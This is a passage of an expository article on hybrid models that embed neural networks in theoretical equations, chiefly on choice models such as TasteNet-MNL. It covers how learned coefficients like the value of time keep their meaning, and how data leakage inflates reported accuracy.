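# Hybrid models that tie neural networks to theory so that learned parameters keep their meaning

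## What it means for a learned quantity to have a fixed meaning

A hybrid model combines equations from a domain theory with a neural network and fits both to data. Researchers build such models in transport economics, ecology, hydrology, systems biology and psychology, usually because their theory gives only part of an equation and the network can learn the rest from observations. Unlike an ordinary network, a hybrid model has some learned numbers that are theoretical parameters, meaning quantities the theory defines, such as a traveller's value of time or the decay rate of a protein. People want to use these numbers as the theory defines them. A transport ministry, for example, multiplies a value of time by the minutes that a new railway would save. If the learned number has the right place in the formula but represents something else, the result of that multiplication is useless, even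 if the model predicts well.

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, applies a simple non-linear function to the results and passes them to the next layer, which does the same. Training begins with random weights. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the data, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* (Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch, 2024) attributes the power of such networks to their ability to approximate complex non-linear functions.

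The individual weights of a neural network have no meaning. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the table of weights but not the function. Because different weights can represent the same function, Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, consider it uninformative to ask whether data determine the weights. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, trained a small network to turn a traveller's income and working arrangements into a sensitivity to travel time, and printed its weights. One of its seven hidden units had only zero weights and did nothing. Income entered the seven units with weights between −0.43 and 0.81, but none of these weights is the effect of income.

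The decay rate d in the equation dX/dt = production − d·X, where X is the amount of a protein in a cell, has a unit (per hour) and a definition (the fraction of the protein that disappears per unit of time). A biologist can measure d without the model by stopping production and watching X fall, which isn't possible for a neural network's weight.

### Utility, choice and the value of time

Choice modelling, the study of how people select among a few distinct options, has a well-developed example of coefficients with fixed meanings. Suppose that a commuter can drive, take a bus or share a car. Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, sets out the standard theory, which Daniel McFadden published in 1973. Each option i has a utility for the commuter, who takes the option with the highest. The utility has a systematic part V, which the analyst writes as a weighted sum of measured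 attributes, and a random part ε for whatever the analyst did not measure:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, with Vᵢ = αᵢ + β(time) · timeᵢ + β(cost) · costᵢ

If the random parts are independent of one another and all follow the same extreme-value distribution, the probability that the commuter chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call the whole model the multinomial logit. The analyst fits it by maximum likelihood, finding the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. The weighted sum is the model's parametric structure, meaning that an expert has written down its form and only named quantities remain to be estimated.

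Utility has no natural unit. Doubling every V and the spread of the random parts leaves all the choices the same, so analysts fix the spread by convention. The time coefficient therefore reflects both how much people care about time and how much of their behaviour the measured attributes fail to explain. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the scale. The ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient is the value of time, the money a traveller would give up for a small saving in travel time.

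Small works through a model of 771 San Francisco Bay Area commuters from before the region's rapid-transit system opened. The coefficient is −0.0201 on in-vehicle minutes and −0.0412 on cost, measured in minutes of after-tax wages. Their ratio, 0.49, means that avoiding an hour in the vehicle was worth about 49 percent of an hour's after-tax pay. Someone who took home $20 an hour would have paid roughly $9.80 to avoid an hour of riding. Avoiding an hour of walking, waiting and changing vehicles was worth 129 percent of an hour's after-tax pay.

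Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argue that the standard error of the ratio of a time coefficient to a cost coefficient is undefined, because the estimate always leaves some chance that the true cost coefficient is arbitrarily close to zero, though other choice modellers dispute this. Han and colleagues avoided the division in their simulated data by fixing the cost coefficient at −1, so the time coefficient was already in units of money.

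Planners also use a logit to calculate elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the probability of choosing an option when one of its attributes rises by one percent. In this model it equals (1 − P(i)) · β · x, where x is the attribute's current value. With the Bay Area coefficient, a forty-minute ride that a commuter chooses with probability one half has a time elasticity of 0.5 × (−0.0201) × 40, or about −0.4.

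A coefficient's meaning also depends on the other variables in the equation. The Bay Area model omits car ownership, although including it would improve the fit, because people who drive to work for other reasons are likely to buy a car as a result. Small therefore treats the model as long-run, valid over a period in which households can change the number of cars they own. If car ownership were added, the time coefficient would keep its name and unit but would describe commuters whose cars stay the same.

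### What "interpretable" can mean

Modellers usually call coefficients of this kind interpretable, and they say the same of hybrid models. Han and colleagues noticed that the literature uses the word without a clear definition. They distinguished several meanings and found none of them sufficient.

In one sense, a parameter has a fixed meaning if a person can read it on its own as the effect of something, as they can with a logit coefficient but not a network weight. A readable parameter can still be wrong. In a revised version of *A Neural-embedded Discrete Choice Model*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) fitted two ordinary logit models to simulated choices whose true coefficients they knew. Both models lacked terms in the true formula, so they were misspecified, meaning that the form an expert wrote down did not match the process that produced the data. An analyst who did not know the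 true coefficients would have preferred the fuller model because it predicted 76.0 percent of unseen choices correctly, against 73.9 percent for the simpler one. But its coefficients were about three times as far from the truth, with a root-mean-square error of 0.28 against 0.09.

A stricter usage also depends on where the equation came from. A logit is based on a theory of how people choose, whereas a network that reproduced the same function would not explain why time and cost lead to choices. But the theory may be false. The logit formula implies that a new option draws from the existing ones in proportion to their shares. Small imagines a traveller who is equally likely to drive or take the bus, until a railway opens with the same measured qualities as the bus. The formula gives all three options a probability of one third. In reality the traveller would most likely still drive half the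 time and split the other half between bus and train. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) presents this as a basic tension in the field, because economists favour such models for their interpretability but the most widely used ones impose strong and possibly unrealistic limits on how people substitute one option for another.

Sifringer and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, divide the utility into a part that an expert specifies and a part that a network learns. Han and colleagues report that they call the model interpretable if fitting recovers the true values of the parameters in the expert's part. This criterion comes closest to what the user of a learned parameter wants, but it covers only the expert's part, and the network's part can still produce answers that make no sense.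 Researchers also can't check it directly on real travellers, because nobody knows their true coefficients. They usually run a parameter-recovery test instead, generating data from known values and checking whether fitting returns them.

A model is most often called interpretable if an analyst can derive behavioural indicators from it, such as elasticities and values of time. Almost any network meets this criterion, because the analyst can change an input slightly and record how the predicted probabilities change. Han and colleagues reject the criterion because of 2018 work by Wang and Zhao, in which individual trained networks gave values of time that were negative, zero or infinite, and choice probabilities that sometimes rose with cost. The indicators looked reasonable only when averaged over many networks or over the whole population. A planner who wants to know how one group of commuters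 would respond to a toll cannot use such an average.

Han and colleagues therefore tighten the definition. An interpretable model must give credible answers to "what will happen if" questions, and the answers must be credible for a single trained model and a single kind of person. Credible answers are consistent with prior knowledge. For example, raising the price of an option should not make it more popular, and nobody should pay to make a journey longer. This test rules out absurd answers but not errors of ordinary size. Values of time of $12 and $25 an hour are both credible for the same commuter, though at most one is right. Han and colleagues also grant that prior knowledge can change.

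A "what if" question can also be ambiguous about whether other attributes change in response. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, consider a rise in income. With a logit, or with a hybrid model whose network computes the coefficients, the analyst changes income and leaves car ownership as it was. If higher income leads households to buy cars, the calculation misses the resulting change in travel. Coefficients fitted to observed choices describe how utility varies among the people in the data, not necessarily how the same people would respond to a deliberate change. Yun and colleagues learn a directed graph of which traveller attributes influence which, and pass each change through the graph before they recompute the choices. The graph is also learned from observational data, so its arrows depend on further assumptions.

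### Where a network can stand

The practice of placing neural networks inside scientific models began in chemical engineering. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow while an operator feeds in nutrients. They used first principles to describe part of the process and a neural network to estimate process parameters that were unmeasured and hard to derive. The combined model interpolated and extrapolated better than a network alone. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, credit the paper with also showing that built-in knowledge reduces the data a network needs and improves understanding of the process. Thompson and Kramer soon proposed a different arrangement, which adds a network's output to simple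 mass-balance equations to correct them, and control engineers pursued related ideas under the name "grey-box modelling".

The most direct arrangement is still Psichogios and Ungar's, in which a network supplies parameters to an equation. A chemist may write the rate at which a reactant disappears as dc/dt = −k·c and let a network compute the rate constant k from the temperature, the concentration c and the time elapsed, because the catalyst loses its strength in a complicated way. In choice modelling, Han and colleagues' TasteNet-MNL computes each traveller's time coefficient from personal characteristics. A network used this way is a coefficient function, and each output takes the name of the parameter it supplies to the equation.

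Sifringer and colleagues leave the expert's coefficients as constants and add the network's output to the utility: V = expert's formula + g(other variables). The network term g has no specific counterpart in the theory and is meant to capture what the expert's formula misses.

Loman and Baker replace an unknown function inside a differential equation with a neural network. For example, if a protein promotes its own production, its level X might follow dX/dt = h(X) − d·X. Biologists often write h as a Hill function, a saturating curve with three parameters, but Loman and Baker regard such choices as heuristic. When a network represents h, the curve's shape is not fixed in advance, while d remains an ordinary constant. The network learns a whole function, but that function still has a definite meaning because h(X) is the rate of production at protein level X.

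Networks can also infer hidden quantities from observations. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, mentions autoencoders that do this. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses data into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the data from them. If the decoder contains the equation of a swinging pendulum, the encoder's outputs serve as the frequency and damping rate that the equation needs. Without such a tie, the compressed numbers have no fixed meaning. *Combining discrete choice models and neural networks through embeddings* addresses a similar problem with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network learns to represent categories. Their dimensions had no definitive meaning in earlier work, so the paper associates each dimension with one choice alternative.

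The position of the network also determines how much the theory contributes. Schweidtmann and colleagues give the example y = x₃/(x₃ + p) · f(x₁, x₂), in which the effect of x₃ has a known form and a network supplies f. Four experiments can then be enough where eight would otherwise be needed, and the predictions hold for untested values of x₃ as long as the same mechanism operates. The theory contributes less when the network only corrects the output of a complete theoretical model, because the correction is generally unreliable outside the range of the training data. In either position, an error in the theoretical equations biases the whole model.

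### Physics-informed networks and explanations after training

*Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) introduced physics-informed neural networks, in which the network represents the solution of an equation. For the reaction above, the network would take a time t and return the concentration c(t). Training would minimise the sum of two penalties: the mismatch with the measured concentrations, and the amount by which dc/dt + k·c differs from zero at a set of chosen times. The equation is a soft constraint because training penalises violations but doesn't rule them out. In Loman and Baker's models, the equation is a hard constraint, built into the model's form. The network is a term in the equation, and a solver integrates the equation to obtain each prediction.

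Schweidtmann and colleagues say that a physics-informed network needs a rigorous equation and is mainly a fast substitute for it, whereas a hybrid model suits processes that are only partly understood. The boundary is less sharp than that, because *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Extensions* (Raissi, Perdikaris and colleagues, 2024) includes models with missing physics in the scope of physics-informed networks.

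Other researchers train an unrestricted network and explain it afterwards. In travel research they usually do this with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides each prediction among the inputs. These shares describe the fitted model. Yun and colleagues point out that an input can receive a large share because it is correlated with other inputs, even if changing it would have little effect on anyone's behaviour. No theory of travel defines a SHAP value, so there is nothing outside the model to compare it with.

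The modeller decides what the outputs of a hybrid model mean before fitting it to data. Han and colleagues write of outputs with "designated meanings". For example, a modeller designates an output as the time coefficient by multiplying it by travel time. Their revised paper gives a reason to expect this to work. The weights may differ greatly from one training run to the next, but the logit equation constrains the outputs, which can therefore stay relatively stable. Takeishi explains that this can fail because a sufficiently flexible network can fit all the variation in the data by itself, whatever values the scientific parameters take. The parameters are then no longer identifiable (the observations and the model's assumptions do not fix them to a single value), though the predictions can still be excellent. Schweidtmann and colleagues find that this problem gets very little attention in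 the prevailing ways of fitting hybrid models. The label on an output records what the modeller intended it to be, so something other than the label must establish that the fitted value has that meaning.

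## Networks that predict the coefficients of a theoretical equation

People differ in what they would pay to save ten minutes, and planners need to know how. With an ordinary logit, the analyst has to guess the pattern in advance and write it into the utility function as products, such as income × travel time. Han and colleagues point out that with more than a few characteristics, it is hard to test every possible formula, and the true one may be left out. Their TasteNet-MNL keeps the logit's trade-off between time and cost, but uses a neural network to learn how the coefficients depend on the traveller's characteristics. They printed the weights of one trained network, so a reader can trace the calculation from a traveller's income to their value of time. They tested the model on simulated travellers with known tastes and on a real survey.

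### From a person's characteristics to a choice

TasteNet-MNL divides the data in two. A person's characteristics, such as income and working hours, go into the network. The attributes of the options, such as travel time and fare, go directly into the utility formula. With one hidden layer, the network computes a coefficient as

β(z) = T[ b + Σₕ vₕ · A(aₕ + Σⱼ wₕⱼ zⱼ) ]

Here z lists the characteristics, h runs over the hidden units, and a, b, v and w are weights that training has to find. The function A makes the network non-linear. In the example below it is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output function T can keep a coefficient from taking the wrong sign. The logit then uses the result like any other coefficient:

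V = α + β(time)(z) · time + β(cost)(z) · cost

The softmax formula turns the utilities into choice probabilities. The analyst can let the network supply every coefficient, including the constant α, or estimate some of them as ordinary constants.

Training fits the network and the logit together by maximum likelihood. Nobody can give the network correct values of time to imitate, because a survey contains choices and not coefficients. Instead, the training program computes the coefficients from the current weights, works out the probability of each recorded choice, and adjusts all the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. For a single choice, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the time coefficient is

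time(chosen) − Σⱼ P(j) · timeⱼ

The correction to the time coefficient is the travel time of the chosen option minus the model's expected travel time. If the person chose a faster option than expected, the difference is negative, and training makes the coefficient more negative, so time counts for more. The cost coefficient is corrected in the same way, using costs. An output becomes a time coefficient because the utility multiplies it by time, which makes every correction to it a difference in travel time.

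Keeping the attributes of the trip out of the network's inputs matters just as much. For a given person, β(z) is the same however long the trip takes, so one extra minute changes the utility by exactly β(z). If travel time were also an input to the network, one extra minute would change the utility by β + time · ∂β/∂time. The network's output would then no longer be the quantity a planner needs to multiply by minutes saved.

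Statisticians call this arrangement a varying-coefficient model, although Han and colleagues don't use the term. It is a regression in which the coefficient on one variable is a smooth function of another. The effect of a drug dose might change with age, for example. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who described these models in 1993, estimated the functions with splines and other smoothing methods, which work best when each coefficient depends on only one or two variables. A network can take a dozen characteristics and their combinations. However, smoothing methods usually come with confidence intervals for the curves, and Han and colleagues give none for their network's coefficients.

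Without its hidden layer, TasteNet-MNL reduces to an ordinary logit that includes the product of each characteristic with each attribute, so comparing the two models shows what the non-linear layer adds.

### A worked travel choice

Han and colleagues simulated travellers who choose between two options, numbered 0 and 1. Time is in minutes, cost is in dollars and income is in dollars per minute. Because the cost coefficient is −1, utility is in dollars too. The true time coefficient is

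β(time) = −0.1 − 0.5·inc − 0.1·full + 0.05·flex − 0.2·inc·full + 0.05·inc·flex + 0.1·full·flex

where full is 1 for a full-time worker and flex is 1 for someone with a flexible schedule. Consider a full-time employee with a fixed schedule who earns $30 an hour, or 0.5 dollars a minute. The coefficient is −0.1 − 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.55, so a minute is worth 55 cents and an hour $33. The units are easy to get wrong. An analyst who entered the income as 30 would get a value of time above $1,200 an hour.

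The trained network never received this formula. It has seven hidden units, and for this employee its printed weights give the following:

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum of inputs | After the rectifier | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.462 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.049 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| 3 | 0.948 | 0.948 | −0.364 | −0.345 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.674 | −0.360 | −0.242 |
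| 5 | 0.589 | 0.589 | −0.194 | −0.115 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.026 | 0 | 0.491 | 0 |
| Constant | | | | 0.092 |
| **Time coefficient** | | | | **−0.549** |

The network's estimate of the value of time is $32.96 an hour, four cents from the true value. Only the total has a meaning, because its parts do not enter the utility separately.

Suppose that option 1 takes 10 minutes and costs $8, while option 0 takes 20 minutes and costs $2. Option 1 also has a constant of −0.1. (The preprint's text gives −1.0, but its table of coefficients gives −0.1, and a logit with the true formula recovers −0.1003 from the data.) The utilities are

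V₁ = −0.1 − 8 − 0.55 × 10 = −13.6

V₀ = −2 − 0.55 × 20 = −13.0

The faster option saves ten minutes, worth $5.50 to this employee, but costs $6 more. The employee chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 0.35. The time elasticity of that probability is (1 − 0.35) × 10 × (−0.55), or about −3.6, so if the ride takes one percent longer, the employee is about 3.6 percent less likely to choose it.

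A colleague with the same job and pay but a flexible schedule has a true coefficient of −0.375, which means an hour is worth $22.50 to them. The printed network estimates this coefficient as −0.374. The same ten minutes are worth only $3.75 to this colleague, and the probability of choosing the faster option falls to about 0.09.

### Recovering tastes that the researchers know

The simulated data contain 14,000 choices. Han and colleagues used 10,000 for training (6,000 according to an appendix), 2,000 for choosing the network's settings and 2,000 for the final test. They compared TasteNet-MNL with a simple logit that multiplies time by each characteristic separately, and with a fuller logit that adds the product income × full-time × time. They also fitted a random-coefficient version of each logit, in which the time coefficient varies randomly around the average its formula gives. Finally,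 they fitted a logit with the true formula to show the best result an analyst could hope for.

| Model | Correct predictions on test data | Average error in value of time, simulated travellers | Average error, 200 new travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logit | 72.2% | $1.70 an hour | $2.27 an hour |
| Fuller logit | 72.4% | $1.70 an hour | $1.57 an hour |
| TasteNet-MNL | 78.6% | $0.06 an hour | $0.28 an hour |
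| Logit with the true formula | 78.5% | $0.08 an hour | $0.24 an hour |

Even the process that generated the data predicts only 78.7 percent of the test choices, because each choice has a random part. The network was therefore as accurate as a model could be expected to be. The network's elasticities were off by 2 percent on average, compared with 55 and 56 percent for the two logits with incomplete formulas.

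The network's error is five times larger for the 200 new travellers. Han and colleagues spread these travellers' incomes evenly from zero to $60 an hour within each combination of working hours and schedule. In the training data, part-time workers earn around $15 an hour and hardly any earn close to $60, so the network had to extrapolate for part-time workers with high incomes. It extrapolated well here, where the true coefficient is a straight line in income for each combination, but its estimates could have been wrong outside the range of the data if the relationship had been curved.

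To compare the network with the true formula term by term, Han and colleagues regressed the network's predicted time coefficients on the characteristics and their products. Most estimates were close to the true values. The regression gave −0.483 for income (truth −0.5), −0.190 for income × full-time (truth −0.2) and 0.105 for full-time × flexible (truth 0.1). But it gave only 0.018 for income × flexible, about a third of the true 0.05. The logit with the true formula overestimated this small term, at 0.070.

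For the full-time employee above, this error makes almost no difference. The true effect of a flexible schedule is to raise the coefficient by 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.175. The terms recovered from the network give 0.060 + 0.009 + 0.105 = 0.174, because small errors in the other terms offset the underestimated interaction. So the network can be right about a person's value of time even when a term in a regression on its output is wrong. But the wrong term would mislead an analyst who wanted to know whether higher earners gain more from flexible hours.

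In the simple logit, which omits the interactions, the coefficient on a flexible schedule is 0.111, more than double the 0.05 in the true formula. The simple logit has only one coefficient for both full-time and part-time workers, and its value is close to the average effect of a flexible schedule across the two groups in the data. It therefore measures something different from the coefficient of the same name in the true formula.

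The random-coefficient models gave more seriously misleading results. Both estimated statistically significant random variation in the time coefficient, with standard deviations of about 0.05, although the simulation contained none. Because the models omitted the interactions, the variation these caused appeared as differences between people that the characteristics could not explain.

This experiment suited TasteNet-MNL because the simulated travellers followed the logit formula exactly, the network received every characteristic that affected their tastes, and two people with the same characteristics always had the same value of time. The network also had only 36 weights to learn from thousands of choices. Its success shows that it can recover a coefficient function when the equation around it is correct. Han and colleagues suggest trying other forms of non-linearity.

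### Travellers in the Swissmetro survey

Swissmetro was a proposed system of magnetic trains running in tunnels under Switzerland. To estimate demand for it, researchers gave 1,192 travellers nine hypothetical choices each between Swissmetro, an ordinary train and, for those who had one, a car. Han and colleagues kept 10,692 of these choices. The network supplied eight coefficients: three for travel time, two for headway (the interval between departures), one for the type of seat, and the constants for train and Swissmetro. Its inputs were characteristics of the traveller and the trip, such as age, income, luggage and who was paying.

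They compared TasteNet-MNL with three logits of increasing detail. The most detailed logit included every product of one characteristic and one attribute. On the test data, TasteNet-MNL had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.645, against 0.698 for that logit. These values correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 52 and 50 percent for the options people chose. TasteNet-MNL predicted 70.3 percent of choices correctly, compared with 67.8 percent for the logit.

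The average values of time rose by more:

| Option | Fullest logit, francs an hour | TasteNet-MNL, francs an hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 111 | 140 | 26% |
| Swissmetro | 90 | 106 | 17% |
| Car | 81 | 101 | 24% |

Han and colleagues attribute the higher averages to a long tail of travellers with very high values of time. They also varied the income of one kind of traveller, a male commuter between 39 and 54. With TasteNet-MNL, his value of time in a car or on Swissmetro rose steadily with income, which the fullest logit had not shown. Most economists would expect this pattern, so the estimates are credible in Han and colleagues' sense. However, nobody knows the true values for these travellers, and the logit's lower averages are also credible.

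Han and colleagues argue that because the network predicts better, its values are more accurate. Their own simulation contains a counterexample, and their revised paper has a similar one. Letting the time coefficient vary randomly in the simple logit improved its negative log-likelihood on the test data from 0.546 to 0.528, but the root-mean-square error of its coefficients rose slightly, from 0.093 to 0.098.

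Better predictions can also come from the constants in the utility, which have nothing to do with time. TasteNet-MNL changed all eight coefficients at once, and the average constant for the train more than doubled, from 0.37 to 0.80. In *Functional effects models*, Salvadé and Hillel (2025) fitted a logit without any personal characteristics to trips in London and got a test loss of 0.841. When a network supplied only the constants, so that everyone still had the same time coefficients, the loss fell to 0.705. A full model in the style of TasteNet-MNL reached 0.691. Learned constants alone therefore gave about nine-tenths of the improvement on the London trips, and about two-fifths on the Swissmetro survey.

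Some forecasts hardly depend on which values are right. The elasticity of Swissmetro's share of travellers with respect to its travel time is −0.44 in TasteNet-MNL and between −0.41 and −0.45 in the three logits, so all four models give nearly the same estimate of how many passengers a slower Swissmetro would lose. But the choice of model changes the estimated monetary value of the time passengers save by 17 percent.

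### The same person in the training and test data

Han and colleagues split the Swissmetro data at random by individual choice, using about 70 percent of the choices for training. Each respondent had made nine choices, so for a typical test choice, the training data included five or six others by the same person. The probability that it included none is below one in ten thousand.

The network doesn't receive respondents' names, but their characteristics can nearly identify them. The categories in the survey allow 5,760 combinations of sex, age, income, ticket class, season ticket, trip purpose, payer and luggage, almost five for each respondent. If a man with an unusual combination always chooses the car, a flexible network can learn a constant or a time coefficient that fits this one man, and its test score improves when it predicts his remaining choices. Coefficients that seem to describe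 the taste of people with certain characteristics may therefore reflect the habit of a single respondent.

Han and colleagues used the same kind of split to set aside data for choosing the network's settings. They chose 80 hidden units and no penalty on the size of the weights. This network has about 2,000 weights, so there were fewer than four training choices per weight. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a related kind of choice model, cites a rule that neural choice models need at least 50 observations per weight. If Han and colleagues had chosen the settings using data from people who were not in the training data, they might have picked a smaller network or one with a penalty, possibly with a shorter tail of high values of time.

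Researchers call this problem data leakage, and it is common when the same units appear more than once in the data. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) describes it for counties observed over several years. If researchers randomly split a county's years between training and test data, the model can look much better at predicting new cases than it is. Keeping all of a county's years together in either the training or the test data prevents this overlap.

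In travel research, *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode-choice prediction* re-examined three published studies that used travel diaries. People often repeat a trip, make the return journey or travel with someone in their household. When trips were split at random, up to 96 percent of those in a typical validation set had a matching trip by the same mode of travel in the training data. The resulting bias was largest for flexible non-linear models and had led to incorrect conclusions in two of the three studies. In Hillel's conference paper of the same name, non-linear models had only a slight advantage over logistic regression when related trips were kept together.

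Randomly splitting the data by choice measures how well a model predicts new choices by people already in the data. Transport planners rarely need this, because most people who will use a new railway were not surveyed.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) retested TasteNet-MNL in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*. With a random split of the Swissmetro choices, it predicted 70.2 percent correctly, compared with 63.6 percent for a logit. In London, the figures were 72.4 and 70.8 percent. They note that every Swissmetro test choice, and 80.5 percent of those in London, came from someone who also appeared in the training data. In a third survey, about internet-connected wearable devices, they kept each person's choices on the same side of the split. TasteNet-MNL predicted 63.4 percent of these choices correctly and the logit predicted 62.8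 percent, a 0.6-point lead that is not much larger than the 0.4-point spread between training runs.

For Swissmetro they also ran a split by respondent, but without TasteNet-MNL. Two tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables, led the logit by 14.1 and 12.6 points on the random split but by only 5.0 and 7.7 points on new respondents. These models receive the trip attributes as well as the personal characteristics, so TasteNet-MNL might lose a smaller or larger share of its lead than they did, and the size of its advantage on new Swissmetro respondents is unknown.

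The retest also casts doubt on the higher values of time. Wang and colleagues found a median of 73.8 francs an hour with TasteNet-MNL and 91.6 with their logit. The network's value was therefore 19 percent lower, whereas Han and colleagues had found averages 17 to 26 percent higher. Part of the contrast arises because one study reports medians and the other means, and a long tail of high values raises only the mean. Wang and colleagues also let the network set the cost coefficient and used a different logit for comparison. In London, the median value of time on public transport was £8.30 an hour with TasteNet-MNL and £19.80 with the logit. Such differences would change the outcome of many cost-benefit studies, and a gain of one or two points in accuracy does not show which figure is right.

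### Trees and classes in place of the network

Methods other than neural networks can also predict the coefficients. Salvadé and Hillel treat TasteNet-MNL as one member of a family they call functional effects models, in which any method that learns by gradients can turn a person's characteristics into coefficients. A network can supply the constants, the slopes on time and cost, or both. In the Learning-MNL of Sifringer and colleagues, it supplies only the constants. Salvadé and Hillel also use gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees. Each tree sorts people into groups and slightly adjusts each group's coefficient in the direction that lowers the loss.

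The framework was developed for surveys with repeated choices, where older methods have trouble predicting what new people will choose. An analyst can estimate a separate constant for each respondent, but nine choices are too few to do this reliably, and the constants don't apply to anyone outside the survey. A random-coefficient model assumes a distribution of tastes, often normal, and has to use the population average for a new person. A coefficient function can estimate a new person's coefficients from their characteristics alone.

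Salvadé and Hillel tested this on 10,000 simulated people who made ten choices each. The constants depended on four characteristics through an exponential, a square and a logarithm, which are harder to learn than the straight lines in the simulation by Han and colleagues. For 2,000 new people, the average error in the recovered constants was 0.037 for a network, 0.043 for boosted trees and 0.112 for a model with random constants. Every simulated person had the same slopes, so the experiment supports learned constants but does not show how well the method recovers a value of time that varies between people.

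On the Swissmetro survey, boosted trees that supplied both constants and slopes had a test loss of 0.614, compared with 0.670 for the corresponding network. Salvadé and Hillel don't state whether they divided the Swissmetro data by person. On the London data, the network did slightly better, with a loss of 0.691 against 0.699. They also found that trees are more likely than networks to produce extreme negative coefficients, and that requiring coefficients to have the expected sign pushed some slopes towards zero for most people. A cost slope near zero makes the value of time very large, so the model with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the one a planner should use for estimating it.

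All these models give the same coefficients to everyone with the same characteristics, but people of the same age, income and job still differ in their tastes. Han and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model. The coefficients are best read as describing a type of person, not an individual. As one remedy, they propose letting a network assign people to latent classes, which are unobserved groups with different tastes.

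*AllotNet* models moral judgements about how to distribute humanitarian aid by using classes of people, each with its own coefficients. A person's characteristics determine the probability that they belong to each class. The predicted choice probability is an average over the classes, so two people with identical characteristics can have different tastes. Class coefficients are easier to inspect than a separate value for every respondent, but the analyst has to decide what each class represents after seeing its coefficients.

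### Characteristics that influence one another

TasteNet-MNL takes a person's characteristics as a plain list. Yun and colleagues object to such "parallel inputs" because when an analyst changes one characteristic, the others stay as they were. The same problem arose earlier with income and car ownership.

Their model, Neural-BSL (neural-Bayesian structure learning), learns its graph of the characteristics together with the choice model. The researchers first rule out impossible arrows, such as any arrow pointing to gender. For each remaining possible arrow from one characteristic to another, the model estimates the probability that it exists and the strength of the effect. A penalty during training discourages loops in the graph. The researchers train ten versions of the whole model at once, and the spread among them gives an idea of how uncertain the graph is.

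The graph enters the coefficient function through an extra input for each characteristic:

sᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the characteristic itself, and the sum runs over the characteristics with arrows pointing to it. For example, the input for licence-holding combines a person's licence status with their age, gender, education and income. The time coefficient is the sum of a population-wide constant, linear effects of x and s, a few products that the analyst chose, and the output of a small network. Training starts from the coefficients of an ordinary logit, with the additional terms at or near zero, so the model departs from the logit only where this improves the fit to the data.

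To simulate a policy, Neural-BSL removes the arrows pointing to the changed characteristic before it passes the change through the graph.

Yun and colleagues applied the model to 863 commuters in Seoul, who each made six hypothetical choices between bus, subway and on-demand transit, and to 81,086 real trips in London. They never divided one Seoul respondent's choices, or one London household's trips, between the training and test data. With this split, flexibility improved accuracy very little. In Seoul, Neural-BSL predicted 58.4 percent of choices correctly, compared with 58.3 percent for a logit and 59.3 percent for an unrestricted network. In London the figures were 74.2, 74.0 and 74.6 percent.

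The models nevertheless disagree about what would happen after a change:

| Change | Predicted effect | Logit, percentage points | Neural-BSL, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: licence holders aged 50 or over give up their licences | Subway share | −0.23 | +0.53 |
| London: licence holders aged 70 or over give up their licences | Driving share | −0.75 | −1.38 |
| London: everyone is ten years older | Driving share | +0.43 | +2.69 |
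| Seoul: on-demand fares fall by 20 percent | On-demand share | +9.51 | +9.79 |

Fares are not part of the graph, so changing them does not alter travellers' characteristics, but Neural-BSL lets sensitivity to fares vary more flexibly between travellers than the logit does. These differences largely average out in Seoul, but in London making public transport free raises its share by 1.84 percentage points in Neural-BSL and 0.70 in the logit. For the changes in licences and age, most of the disagreement comes from characteristics that Neural-BSL adjusts and the logit holds fixed. In Neural-BSL's simulation for Seoul, for example, giving up a licence sharply reduces car ownership. The two models predict observed choices with similar accuracy, so those predictions cannot show which model's simulated effects are better.

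Neural-BSL's answers are reliable only if the arrows in its graph are correct. Yun and colleagues assume that no unmeasured factor influences several characteristics at once, and they acknowledge that data from a single point in time cannot settle the direction of every arrow. One arrow in the London graph runs from holding a licence to having an age-based fare concession, although entitlement to the concession does not depend on holding a licence. The effect of ageing is also doubtful, because the London sample includes children as young as five and the strong link between age and licences therefore partly reflects the legal driving age. Applying that link to a sixty-year-old who has never driven would give a misleading forecast.

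The coefficient from TasteNet-MNL can be correct despite the objection to parallel inputs, because it describes people with a given income, licence status and number of cars, whatever caused those characteristics. The graph is needed to work out what characteristics people would have after a policy takes effect. Yun and colleagues propose following the same people over time, which would let researchers check whether those who give up their licences also give up their cars.

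## Constraints on sign, range, scale and shape

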